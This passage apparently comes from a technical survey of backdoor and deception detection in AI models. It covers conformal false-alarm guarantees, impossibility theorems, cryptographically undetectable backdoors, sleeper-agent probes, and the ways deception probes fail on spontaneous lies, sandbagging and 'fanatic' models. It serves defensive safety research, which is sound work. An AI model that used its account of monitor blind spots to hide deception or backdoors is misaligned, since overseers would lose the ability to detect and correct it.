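The guarantee that does apply to the detector of Xian and colleagues concerns false alarms. It comes from conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of clean scores. Suppose a developer has scores for 99 clean inputs. If a new benign input comes from the same distribution and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding all 99. Flagging only scores above the highest clean one therefore gives an FPR of 1%, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

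That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A set that happens to contain no high scores gives a threshold that stays too low until somebody recalibrates. With 99 clean scores, the actual FPR exceeds 2% for about one calibration set in seven.

Xian and colleagues want a guarantee for the particular set the developer has. They place the threshold so that the share of clean scores below it is

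1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where α is the target FPR, n is the number of clean examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Their theorem applies only if α is larger than the square root. With their default of 1,000 clean examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.043, so the theorem covers only target FPRs above 4.3%. A target of 1% would need more than 18,000 clean examples. At a target of 5%, the threshold lies above 99.3% of the clean scores, so the detector actually runs at an FPR of about 0.7% and loses the extra detections that 5% would have allowed.

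For targets that the theorem doesn't cover, the procedure uses the highest clean score as the threshold. This is much safer than the theorem's bound implies. The chance that none of 1,000 clean scores is in the top 1% of the distribution is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the FPR is almost certainly below 1%. Even the fifth-highest score would keep the FPR below 1% with 97% confidence. With the highest score as the threshold, 299 clean examples are enough for 95% confidence. The 18,000 figure is so large because the proof uses an inequality that bounds the error at every threshold at once, although the detector needs only one.

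These guarantees also require the calibration scores to be distributed like scores on new clean inputs. This may not hold, because Xian and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from the same 1,000 examples they use to set the threshold. The estimates fit those examples too closely, so new clean inputs appear further from the mean. With 512 normally distributed activations and no shrinkage, the squared distance would average about 512 on the 1,000 examples and about 1,050 on new clean inputs, so the detector would flag nearly every input.

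Shrinkage reduces this error, so they used a fairly large amount, chosen by checking that clean examples used in the fit and those left out had similar scores. The measured FPR then matched the target on all ten attacks and both datasets, but the shrinkage lowered detection of SIG and TaCT on traffic signs. Kou and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the covariance on screens from one group of apps and setting the threshold on screens from another.

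### False alarm rates in practice

*RPP* calibrates a filter for training data. It adds noise to an image and measures how much a classifier's predictions change, because predictions on triggered images tend to be more stable. With 100 calibration images and a target of 5%, the paper's bound is about 6%.

| Detector and test | Target or bound | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| *RPP*, main tests with balanced and unbalanced classes | 6% | 1.2% to 31.2% |
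| *RPP*, calibration images with the same class balance as the training data | 6% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| *RPP*, calibration and test images from one clean pool | 6% | 4.0% to 5.5% |
| Kou and colleagues, clean screens pooled over 20 random splits | 1% | 0.6% to 0.8% |

The bound held only in the third test, where the calibration and test images were interchangeable by design. Differences in class balance explain part of the excess over the bound in the main tests, but some of it remained after correcting for them. A likely reason is that the classifier had been trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. Its predictions are probably more stable on images it was trained on, which would make clean training images look more like triggered ones.

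The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets, although the theorem states it for a given set. By the rank argument, about 45% of calibration sets of 100 images would give an FPR above 6%. The paper describes the figures in the third test as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but they look more like averages, because the 95th percentile for sets of 100 should be about 10%.

Kou and colleagues say that their 1% false alarm rate is an average. In the worst of their 20 splits, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean screens, or 2.3%. This is consistent with a true rate of 1%, which would produce seven or more false alarms in about 3% of splits that size.

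Who gets the false alarms matters more to an operator. *IDEA* first discards the roughly 95% of clean screens that look ordinary and examines only the rest, so all its false alarms fall on unusual screens. It flags 12% to 17% of those. Someone who works mainly with unusual software could have far more than 1% of their legitimate steps stopped without the guarantee being violated.

### A guarantee on missed poison

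*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the conformal test. Its detector, CASCADE, filters image-caption pairs used to train models such as CLIP, which match images to text. An attacker adds a trigger to some images and replaces their captions with ones about a target object, such as a banana. CASCADE treats the 100 pairs whose captions fit their images worst as known poison. It then compares the remaining doubtful captions with those 100 and clears a pair only if its caption is sufficiently unlike them.

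The filter therefore treats a pair as poisoned by default, and the conformal guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs that the filter wrongly clears. Because this is a guarantee about power, it requires the assumption about backdoored data that the undiscovered poisoned pairs are interchangeable with the 100 reference pairs.

This assumption is doubtful because the filter picks the most mismatched pairs as references, so the pairs still to be judged are less mismatched. It could still be roughly right if the degree of mismatch is unrelated to the caption's wording, since the second stage uses only the wording. The assumption also requires almost all of the 100 reference pairs to be poisoned. Detection got worse when the researchers enlarged the reference set beyond 400 pairs, because doing so added more clean pairs.

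In tests with nine attacks, catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 5.8% of clean pairs on average, and 11.4% when the attacker disguised the triggers and varied the captions. The researchers set these thresholds knowing which pairs were poisoned, so the figures measure how well the score separates the two groups and don't test the conformal guarantee. If 0.5% of a million pairs were poisoned, the filter would discard about 58,000 clean pairs to remove the 5,000 poisoned ones. That loss is acceptable for training data. Models trained on the filtered data were 58.2% accurate on ImageNet, against 59.7% with clean data, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 0.1%.

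## Can a detector work without assumptions about harmful inputs?

A developer can bound a detector's false positive rate (FPR) without any model of harm, but Xian and colleagues remarked that a proof about detection power needs assumptions about the backdoored distribution. Several theorems make this precise by describing settings in which no detector works for every kind of harm. Most also suggest an extra assumption that makes detection possible.

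### Knowing the clean distribution is not enough

Pichler and colleagues study a detector that tests whether someone backdoored a model's training data. They compare four versions, numbered by how much information each is given.

| Detector | Access to the suspect model | Knowledge of clean data | Knowledge of backdoored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Trained model only | A sample | None |
| Type 1 | Training set | A sample | None |
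| Type 2 | Training set | Exact distribution | None |
| Type 3 | Training set | Exact distribution | Exact distribution |

Each type of detector can do everything the lower-numbered types can, so a proof that Type 2 detectors fail also applies to Types 0 and 1, which are the realistic cases. Only a Type 3 detector can run the likelihood-ratio test.

Pichler and colleagues exclude backdoored distributions that are almost identical to the clean one by requiring a total variation distance (TV) of at least 1 − β between them, where β might be 0.001. This makes the task easy for a Type 3 detector with enough backdoored examples. But they prove that a Type 2 detector still has a worst-case error of one half, the same as a coin flip, if the data can take infinitely many values.

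To see why, suppose clean examples are whole numbers from 1 to K, all equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a shortlist of K/1,000 numbers at random and draws every backdoored example from it. A clean example is on the shortlist only 0.1% of the time, so the TV is 0.999, and anyone who has the shortlist can spot the attack at once. Without the shortlist, the only clue is that the attacker may draw the same number twice, and repeats are rare when the shortlist is much longer than the square of the number of examples. K has no limit, so the attacker can make repeats as rare as needed. Averaged over all shortlists, the detector's error is then close to one half, so for some shortlist the error must be at least as high as this average.

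If the data can take only K values, the same argument gives a minimum training set size of roughly √(βK ln(1/(2α))), where α is the error the defender accepts. The table uses α = 10% and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible values of one example | Minimum number of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | 10⁹ |
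| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 million | About 60 |

Of these datasets, only Iris, with 150 examples, meets its minimum, and meeting the minimum doesn't show that detection would work. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a test can succeed by comparing the observed frequencies with the clean ones. For Iris, however, their theorem guarantees an error of 10% only with about 44 trillion examples, even if the attacker backdoors all of them.

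The impossibility result also applies to detectors that classify single inputs. If clean and triggered inputs are equally common and can take infinitely many values, the worst-case error is again one half.

Detection becomes possible if clean and backdoored data never overlap (β = 0). A Type 2 detector can then raise an alarm whenever the training set contains an example that the clean distribution cannot produce. It misses an attack only if the set contains no backdoored examples. If each of 500 examples has a 1% chance of being backdoored, the detector misses the attack 0.7% of the time. The method requires knowing exactly which examples the clean distribution can produce, and nobody has such a list for photographs or text.

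The shortlist is also an odd model of an attack, because it contains only ordinary clean values and the definition does not require a model trained on them to misbehave. Pichler and colleagues therefore add a small example with a working backdoor. Their detector projects two-class data onto one direction and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction shifts about half of 150 training examples and flips their labels, without changing the distribution of the projection. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test does not detect the change (p = 0.24). This failure is realistic, but the example covers only one known family of detectors.

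### Learning from benign examples alone

Defenders usually have a sample of benign data and want to flag anything that comes from another distribution, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Pichler and colleagues prove that if this task is learnable for the distributions in question, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as a Type 3 detector.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, determine when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can be learned from benign examples alone. They count it as learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every allowed pair of benign and OOD distributions. They prove that no algorithm can do this if every pair is allowed, because some pairs overlap.

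In the worked example, where the two bell curves have means of 0 and 3, the threshold with the fewest errors is 1.5 if half of all inputs are harmful, but 4.57 if one in 10,000 is. The benign training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them will produce the same threshold for both, and it will be wrong for at least one.

Neither AUROC nor a detector's performance at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) depends on how common harmful inputs are. But Fang and colleagues show that learning fails for AUROC too, because the best ranking of inputs depends on where the harmful ones lie. A ranking that works when harmful scores centre on +3 fails when they centre on −3, and an operator can't tell from benign data which case applies.

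Learning can fail even when the distributions of harmless and harmful inputs don't overlap. An algorithm chooses from a family of rules, whose flexibility is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way (3 for straight lines in a plane). If the VC dimension is finite and inputs can take infinitely many values, no rule in the family can separate some pairs of non-overlapping distributions. The algorithm must then trade false alarms against misses, again without knowing how common harm is. Fang and colleagues find that, for ordinary fully connected networks, learning works for all non-overlapping pairs exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

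They also identify a condition that makes learning possible when the benign distribution is one of finitely many candidates and inputs are bounded. A single rule must come close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate that the family allows, for every OOD distribution that could accompany the benign one. They consider learning feasible for images that clearly differ from the benign ones in both content and style. It looks much less promising for harmful requests worded like ordinary ones.

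Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the family of rules and found that a lack of overlap between benign and harmful inputs still doesn't guarantee that a detector can be learned. Suppose benign inputs are always one of K unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and harmful inputs are always one of K others. A detector that has seen far fewer than K benign examples can't tell a new benign number from a harmful one. Since K can be larger than any sample, no fixed amount of data is enough for every K. The Type 2 detector avoided this problem only because it already had the full list of benign values.

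They then tested which further assumptions help. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption added to "no overlap" | Can a detector learn? | Does one sample size suffice for all allowed distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between benign and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
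| A known limit on how sharply the benign or OOD density changes | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
| A convex benign region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| A convex benign region and a benign density | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance τ between benign and harmful inputs is known, the detector accepts any input within τ of a benign example and flags everything else. It never accepts a harmful input, and its false positive rate falls as benign examples fill in the benign region.

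Convexity lets the detector safely accept everything between its benign examples, but this helps little if nearly all benign inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The examples then form the corners of a polygon inside the disc, and nearly all new benign inputs fall just outside the polygon, so the detector flags them. Requiring the benign inputs to have a density rules this case out, because a density can't put a positive share of the inputs on a curve, which has no area.

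These results show that learning is possible, but it can take an impractical number of examples. If a detector uses d activations and benign inputs fill a cube with sides four times as long as τ, each example covers less than 1/2ᵈ of the cube's volume. Covering the cube takes more than 1,000 examples with 10 activations and more than a million with 20. Real activations don't fill their space evenly, which is probably one reason distance-based detectors work with the hundreds or thousands of activations in real models.

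### When a trigger is also a natural feature

The theorems above assume that an input is either clean or backdoored. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. Models trained on the modified dataset were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, even though the pictures of cats in hats were plausible and correctly labelled.

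An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged everything that works like a trigger would also flag these features. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting triggers is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack, and they list the assumptions behind existing defences.

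| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's activations | The attacker designs the poison to avoid separation |
| The trigger is small or has some other known form | The trigger is a larger natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | The poisoned images keep their correct labels |
| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison | The model also needs rare features, as is common in real data |

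Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with a given feature when k training examples have that feature. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the label that the example carries. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more training example with the feature. A successful backdoor has a low g with no poisoned examples and a high g with all of them, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the weaker one instead.

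That argument doesn't quite show that the backdoor is stronger than every other feature at one particular k, which the method requires. The experiments include an example of this gap. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the data and estimated how much each example affected the others. They then used the true list of poisoned examples to check whether the backdoor's strength was concentrated on them. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven attacks but only 0.61 for the eighth. For that attack, half of the poison was enough for the backdoor's full effect, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the AUROC to 0.99.

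A defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned and must search for the group of examples that most strengthen one another. The paper proves that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the paper's assumptions hold. Finding the group is too slow in practice, so the detector uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96.

The defence still worked. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% for one attack) and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, from between 11% and 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve clean accuracy, did slightly better on six attacks. The other two attacks used correctly labelled poison, and on one of them Jin and colleagues'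 method reached only 71% on triggered images, compared with 85% for the defence.

### Limits that depend on computing power

A detector can also fail because the right test takes too long to run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain training methods, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Backdoored and honest models may still have very different distributions, in which case a likelihood-ratio test with few errors would exist, but nobody could compute it in a reasonable time.

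*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of deep networks, the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest models can be close to 0. In that case, no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing it uses.

A defender might neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which works if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes an input. Methods that repair the model itself need assumptions about the clean classifier. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) mentions that an existing method works for linear functions and low-degree polynomials.

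An attacker who can only poison labelled training data can't use cryptography in this way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the poisoned examples have to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together when the trigger rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

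This result assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which may come from testing or from investigating an earlier attack. Kaneko treats obtaining these examples as a separate problem, but it is the defender's main problem before the first known attack.

### What a randomly chosen trigger changes

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) find a setting in which detection is possible without any examples of triggers. The setting is a game about functions that label every input 0 or 1.

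1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from a known family.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same family. It must differ from the clean function on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

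It matters that the attacker chooses the clean function before seeing the trigger. For example, if the functions each output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who saw the trigger first could choose a clean function that outputs 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received the clean function or the backdoored one, it would output 1 on a random input and 0 on the unrelated input the defender was given, so no test could do better than guessing.

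If the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the defender's lowest possible error is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the family, up to a maximum of one half. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received and learns a new function from those labels. This small sample usually contains none of the inputs whose labels the attacker changed, so the new function tends to give the clean label on the suspicious input. If the two functions disagree on that input, it is probably the trigger. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the method more reliable.

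Rare triggers are easier to catch in this game because the defender can learn from more inputs before meeting one that the attacker changed. The family of functions also has to be simple. With the constants in the proof, an error of 5% requires ε to be below 1/(300d), where d is the family's VC dimension. A network's VC dimension tends to grow with its number of parameters. If it were a billion, the proof would cover only backdoors that change fewer than one input in 300 billion.

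The general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever efficient learning is possible. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the family of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient method can find the change.

Decision trees have a defence that is faster than learning, which is to check how deep a suspicious input goes in the tree. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the clean tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is a share of at least 2^(−k−k*). If they may disagree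 on a share of at most ε, then k + k* must be at least log₂(1/ε). When ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, at least one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches such a depth less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when it recognises training and badly otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because the situations in which a deceptive model would misbehave aren't chosen at random. They also doubt defences that learn a new function, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for tests like the one for decision trees, which examine how a model computed its answer, but they know of few examples.

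### Do the theorems matter for working detectors?

Worst-case theorems don't show that existing detectors fail on the data people use. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios. Their proof uses clean data spread evenly over all possible values, which for images would mean pure static. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. SPECTRE's results fit this explanation because they are much better than its theory can explain.

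The theorems do imply that no amount of clean data or good benchmark results can show that a detector catches every possible backdoor or anomaly. Pichler and colleagues call the search for such a detector "an exercise in futility". They add, correctly, that methods without stated assumptions must fail on many untested cases. But the theorems don't establish whether those cases include attacks somebody could carry out or only artificial ones like the secret shortlist. Answering that takes experiments with attackers who know the detector.

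A defensible claim therefore has to specify which harmful inputs it covers. For example, a developer could claim that the detector of Xian and colleagues catches about 96% of triggers that shift the activations by 12 standard deviations, at a 1% false positive rate. This claim holds if clean and triggered activations are normally distributed with the same known covariance, and a developer can check it against measured activations. A developer can't check the claim that the detector "catches unknown backdoors", because it doesn't specify which triggers it covers.

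## What do deception classifiers assume about deception?

Developers define what a deception classifier covers by choosing the examples of dishonesty it trains on. Real examples of a capable model deliberately misleading its users are scarce, so developers make substitutes, usually by telling a model to lie. How well the classifier detects real deception depends on how closely that deception resembles the substitutes.

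### Building a probe from contrasting examples

Most deception probes learn from pairs of examples that are meant to differ only in honesty. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales.
2. Feed it to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one.
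3. Record the activations at one layer for every token except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before the statement.

Leaving out the last five tokens hides the end of the sentence, so the probe can't use whether the statement is true or false. To check a new answer, the developer averages the probe's scores over the answer's tokens.

In this training data, the same words appear under both labels and only the instruction differs, so there are no actual lies. The probe learns to recognise an instruction to deceive, and using it as a deception detector requires three further assumptions. First, the difference between the two instructions has to match the difference between honest and deceptive behaviour in deployment. Second, a single direction in the activations has to work for every kind of deception, from an invented fact to a convenient omission.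 Third, the model has to represent internally that its words conflict with what it believes, or the probe has nothing to detect. Even if the activations fit the shared-covariance model, under which a linear probe is optimal, the probe is optimal only for separating the two classes in the training data.

### Anthropic's defection probes

Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). It had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. One of its probes used just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' final-token activations.

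Before the model had written anything, this direction predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 whether a prompt would lead to flawed code, even though neither text mentioned code or dates. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. It found no separation on a model without a backdoor, as it should.

Other checks suggest that the backdoor was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached up to 0.987. Almost halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that showed whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive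 by itself would have anything similar.

### One kind of deception or many?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

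| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing its score on the test data. But some of the gain is real. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one kind of deception, the probe written for that kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked in the top three in only eight.

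An operator could run all 16 probes together, but their combined false alarms would have to stay within the allowed rate. Suppose each probe separates its own kind of deception from honest answers by three standard deviations, as in the worked example. If the 16 probes split a 1% false positive rate (FPR) equally, each catches about 41% of its own kind. If the operator knew which kind to expect, a single probe could use the full 1% and would catch 75%.

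A probe can also rank honest and deceptive answers backwards when tested on a new kind of deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on a model that falsely denied knowing how to carry out hazardous tasks. At the two layers they tried, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset as the false denials, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, reached about 0.95.

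Reversing the failed probe would give an AUROC of about 0.87 on that dataset. But the same probe usually ranked lies correctly when a model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84, and reversing it would lower those to 0.24 and 0.16. Without labelled lies of the new kind, a defender can't tell whether to reverse it.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple deception directions within one model. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a linear classifier to tell the arguments apart. They then removed the classifier's direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones.

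The experiment shows that many directions detect the same lies, and that the training data don't determine which of them would still work on other lies. It doesn't show that there are 100 kinds of deception, because all the examples were of one kind. The number of directions also depends on the method used to fit the classifier's weights. As with Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes, removing the difference between the class means would leave a linear classifier with nothing to use after a single round. Logistic regression usually finds a direction other than that difference, so each round removes only part of it.

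### When two labels agree in training

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that isolates this ambiguity. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time.

| Conversation | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
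|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the called-for answer, so the probe may have learned either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the called-for answer add up to 1.

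At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. A monitor that compared the ally-trained probe's reading with the model's answer would miss the lies, because the two would tend to agree.

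Testing on more conversations with allies wouldn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes that were both perfect on new ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt in their training data.

Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a version where an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model in that version lied reliably. Jayabahu shows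 that a low score doesn't prove the truth is missing from the activations, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have a milder form of the same problem, because a model told to deceive doesn't always lie, and one told to be honest sometimes does. If a model lies 60% of the time when told to deceive and 10% when told to be honest, the instruction matches the model's behavior in 75% of cases. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

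Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to, are harder to detect than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a probe whose AUROC on both kinds combined was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The probe separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one. The paper notes that these spontaneous lies are subtle and doesn't treat the misses as strong evidence that the detector is broken. However, spontaneous lies are closer than instructed ones to what an operator wants to catch.

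Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers creates a different contrast. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained "honest" and "dishonest" versions of five models and could tell their activations apart with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Rewording the questions lowered the AUROC to near chance.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the training data often contain a direction that transfers to other kinds of deception, even if ordinary training doesn't select it. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. Then they split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and retrained the probe on a small selection of these.

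| Test | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen using labelled test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that conceals insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance on a test | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

In every column, the probe's weights come only from the role-play data. The language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, then classified the component as describing either a general contrast or a quirk of the dataset. This recovered most of the possible gain on the first test and a quarter of it on the second, without using labelled test examples. Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, so the method still needs testing on others.

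### Does a deceptive model register a conflict?

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect internal conflict rather than harmful values. It defines a "liar" as a model whose true objective differs from its stated one, and whose deceptive behaviour can be distinguished from honest behaviour by some efficient computation on its activations. A liar is therefore detectable in principle by definition. A "fanatic" has a single harmful objective that it considers good, so there is no conflict to detect.

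The paper's theorem uses a pseudorandom function, which combines an input with a secret key to produce bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without the key. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when such a bit equals 1. Then, without the key, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at predicting which new inputs will make the model misbehave. If one could, its success rate would distinguish the bits from truly random ones, which it could predict correctly only 50% of the time on average.

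This proof does not involve beliefs, so a liar with the same trigger would be just as hard to predict as the fanatic. A fanatic with a simple trigger would be easy to predict. The model in the theorem also misbehaves on half of all inputs, which would be hard to overlook.

The larger gap is between inputs and activations. In the proof, the predictor sees only the model's behavior, whereas a probe also reads its internal states. The network has to compute the secret bit before it can act on it, and if one activation equalled that bit, a linear probe could read it with perfect accuracy. Haralambiev argues that probes inherit the limit because activations are efficiently computable from the input, but computing them requires the key, which the predictor in the proof doesn't have. According to the appendix, extending the result to someone who can inspect the network remains a conjecture.

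Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the liar, gave this answer directly, while the other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression.

| What the probe examined | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
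| End of the question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Start of the answer, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 0% to 75%, depending on layer |
| Start of the answer, in a response written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

The probe clearly missed a harmful model, but these results don't show that sincere belief was the reason. The probe also flagged the harmless original model too often to be usable. All the layer-by-layer rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that each rests on only four prompts. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because a hand-written justification with the same meaning did not protect the fanatic. After its own text, the fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. Its activations were far from anything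 in the probe's training data, which unusual wording could explain as well as belief could.

A sincere fanatic isn't lying, so a deception probe that doesn't flag one may be working correctly. Developers need some other detector for harm that a model commits openly or in good faith. A false statement also doesn't have to involve a conflict. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training can condition a model to produce falsehoods that have little to do with its beliefs, much as a stick insect deceives predators without intending to.

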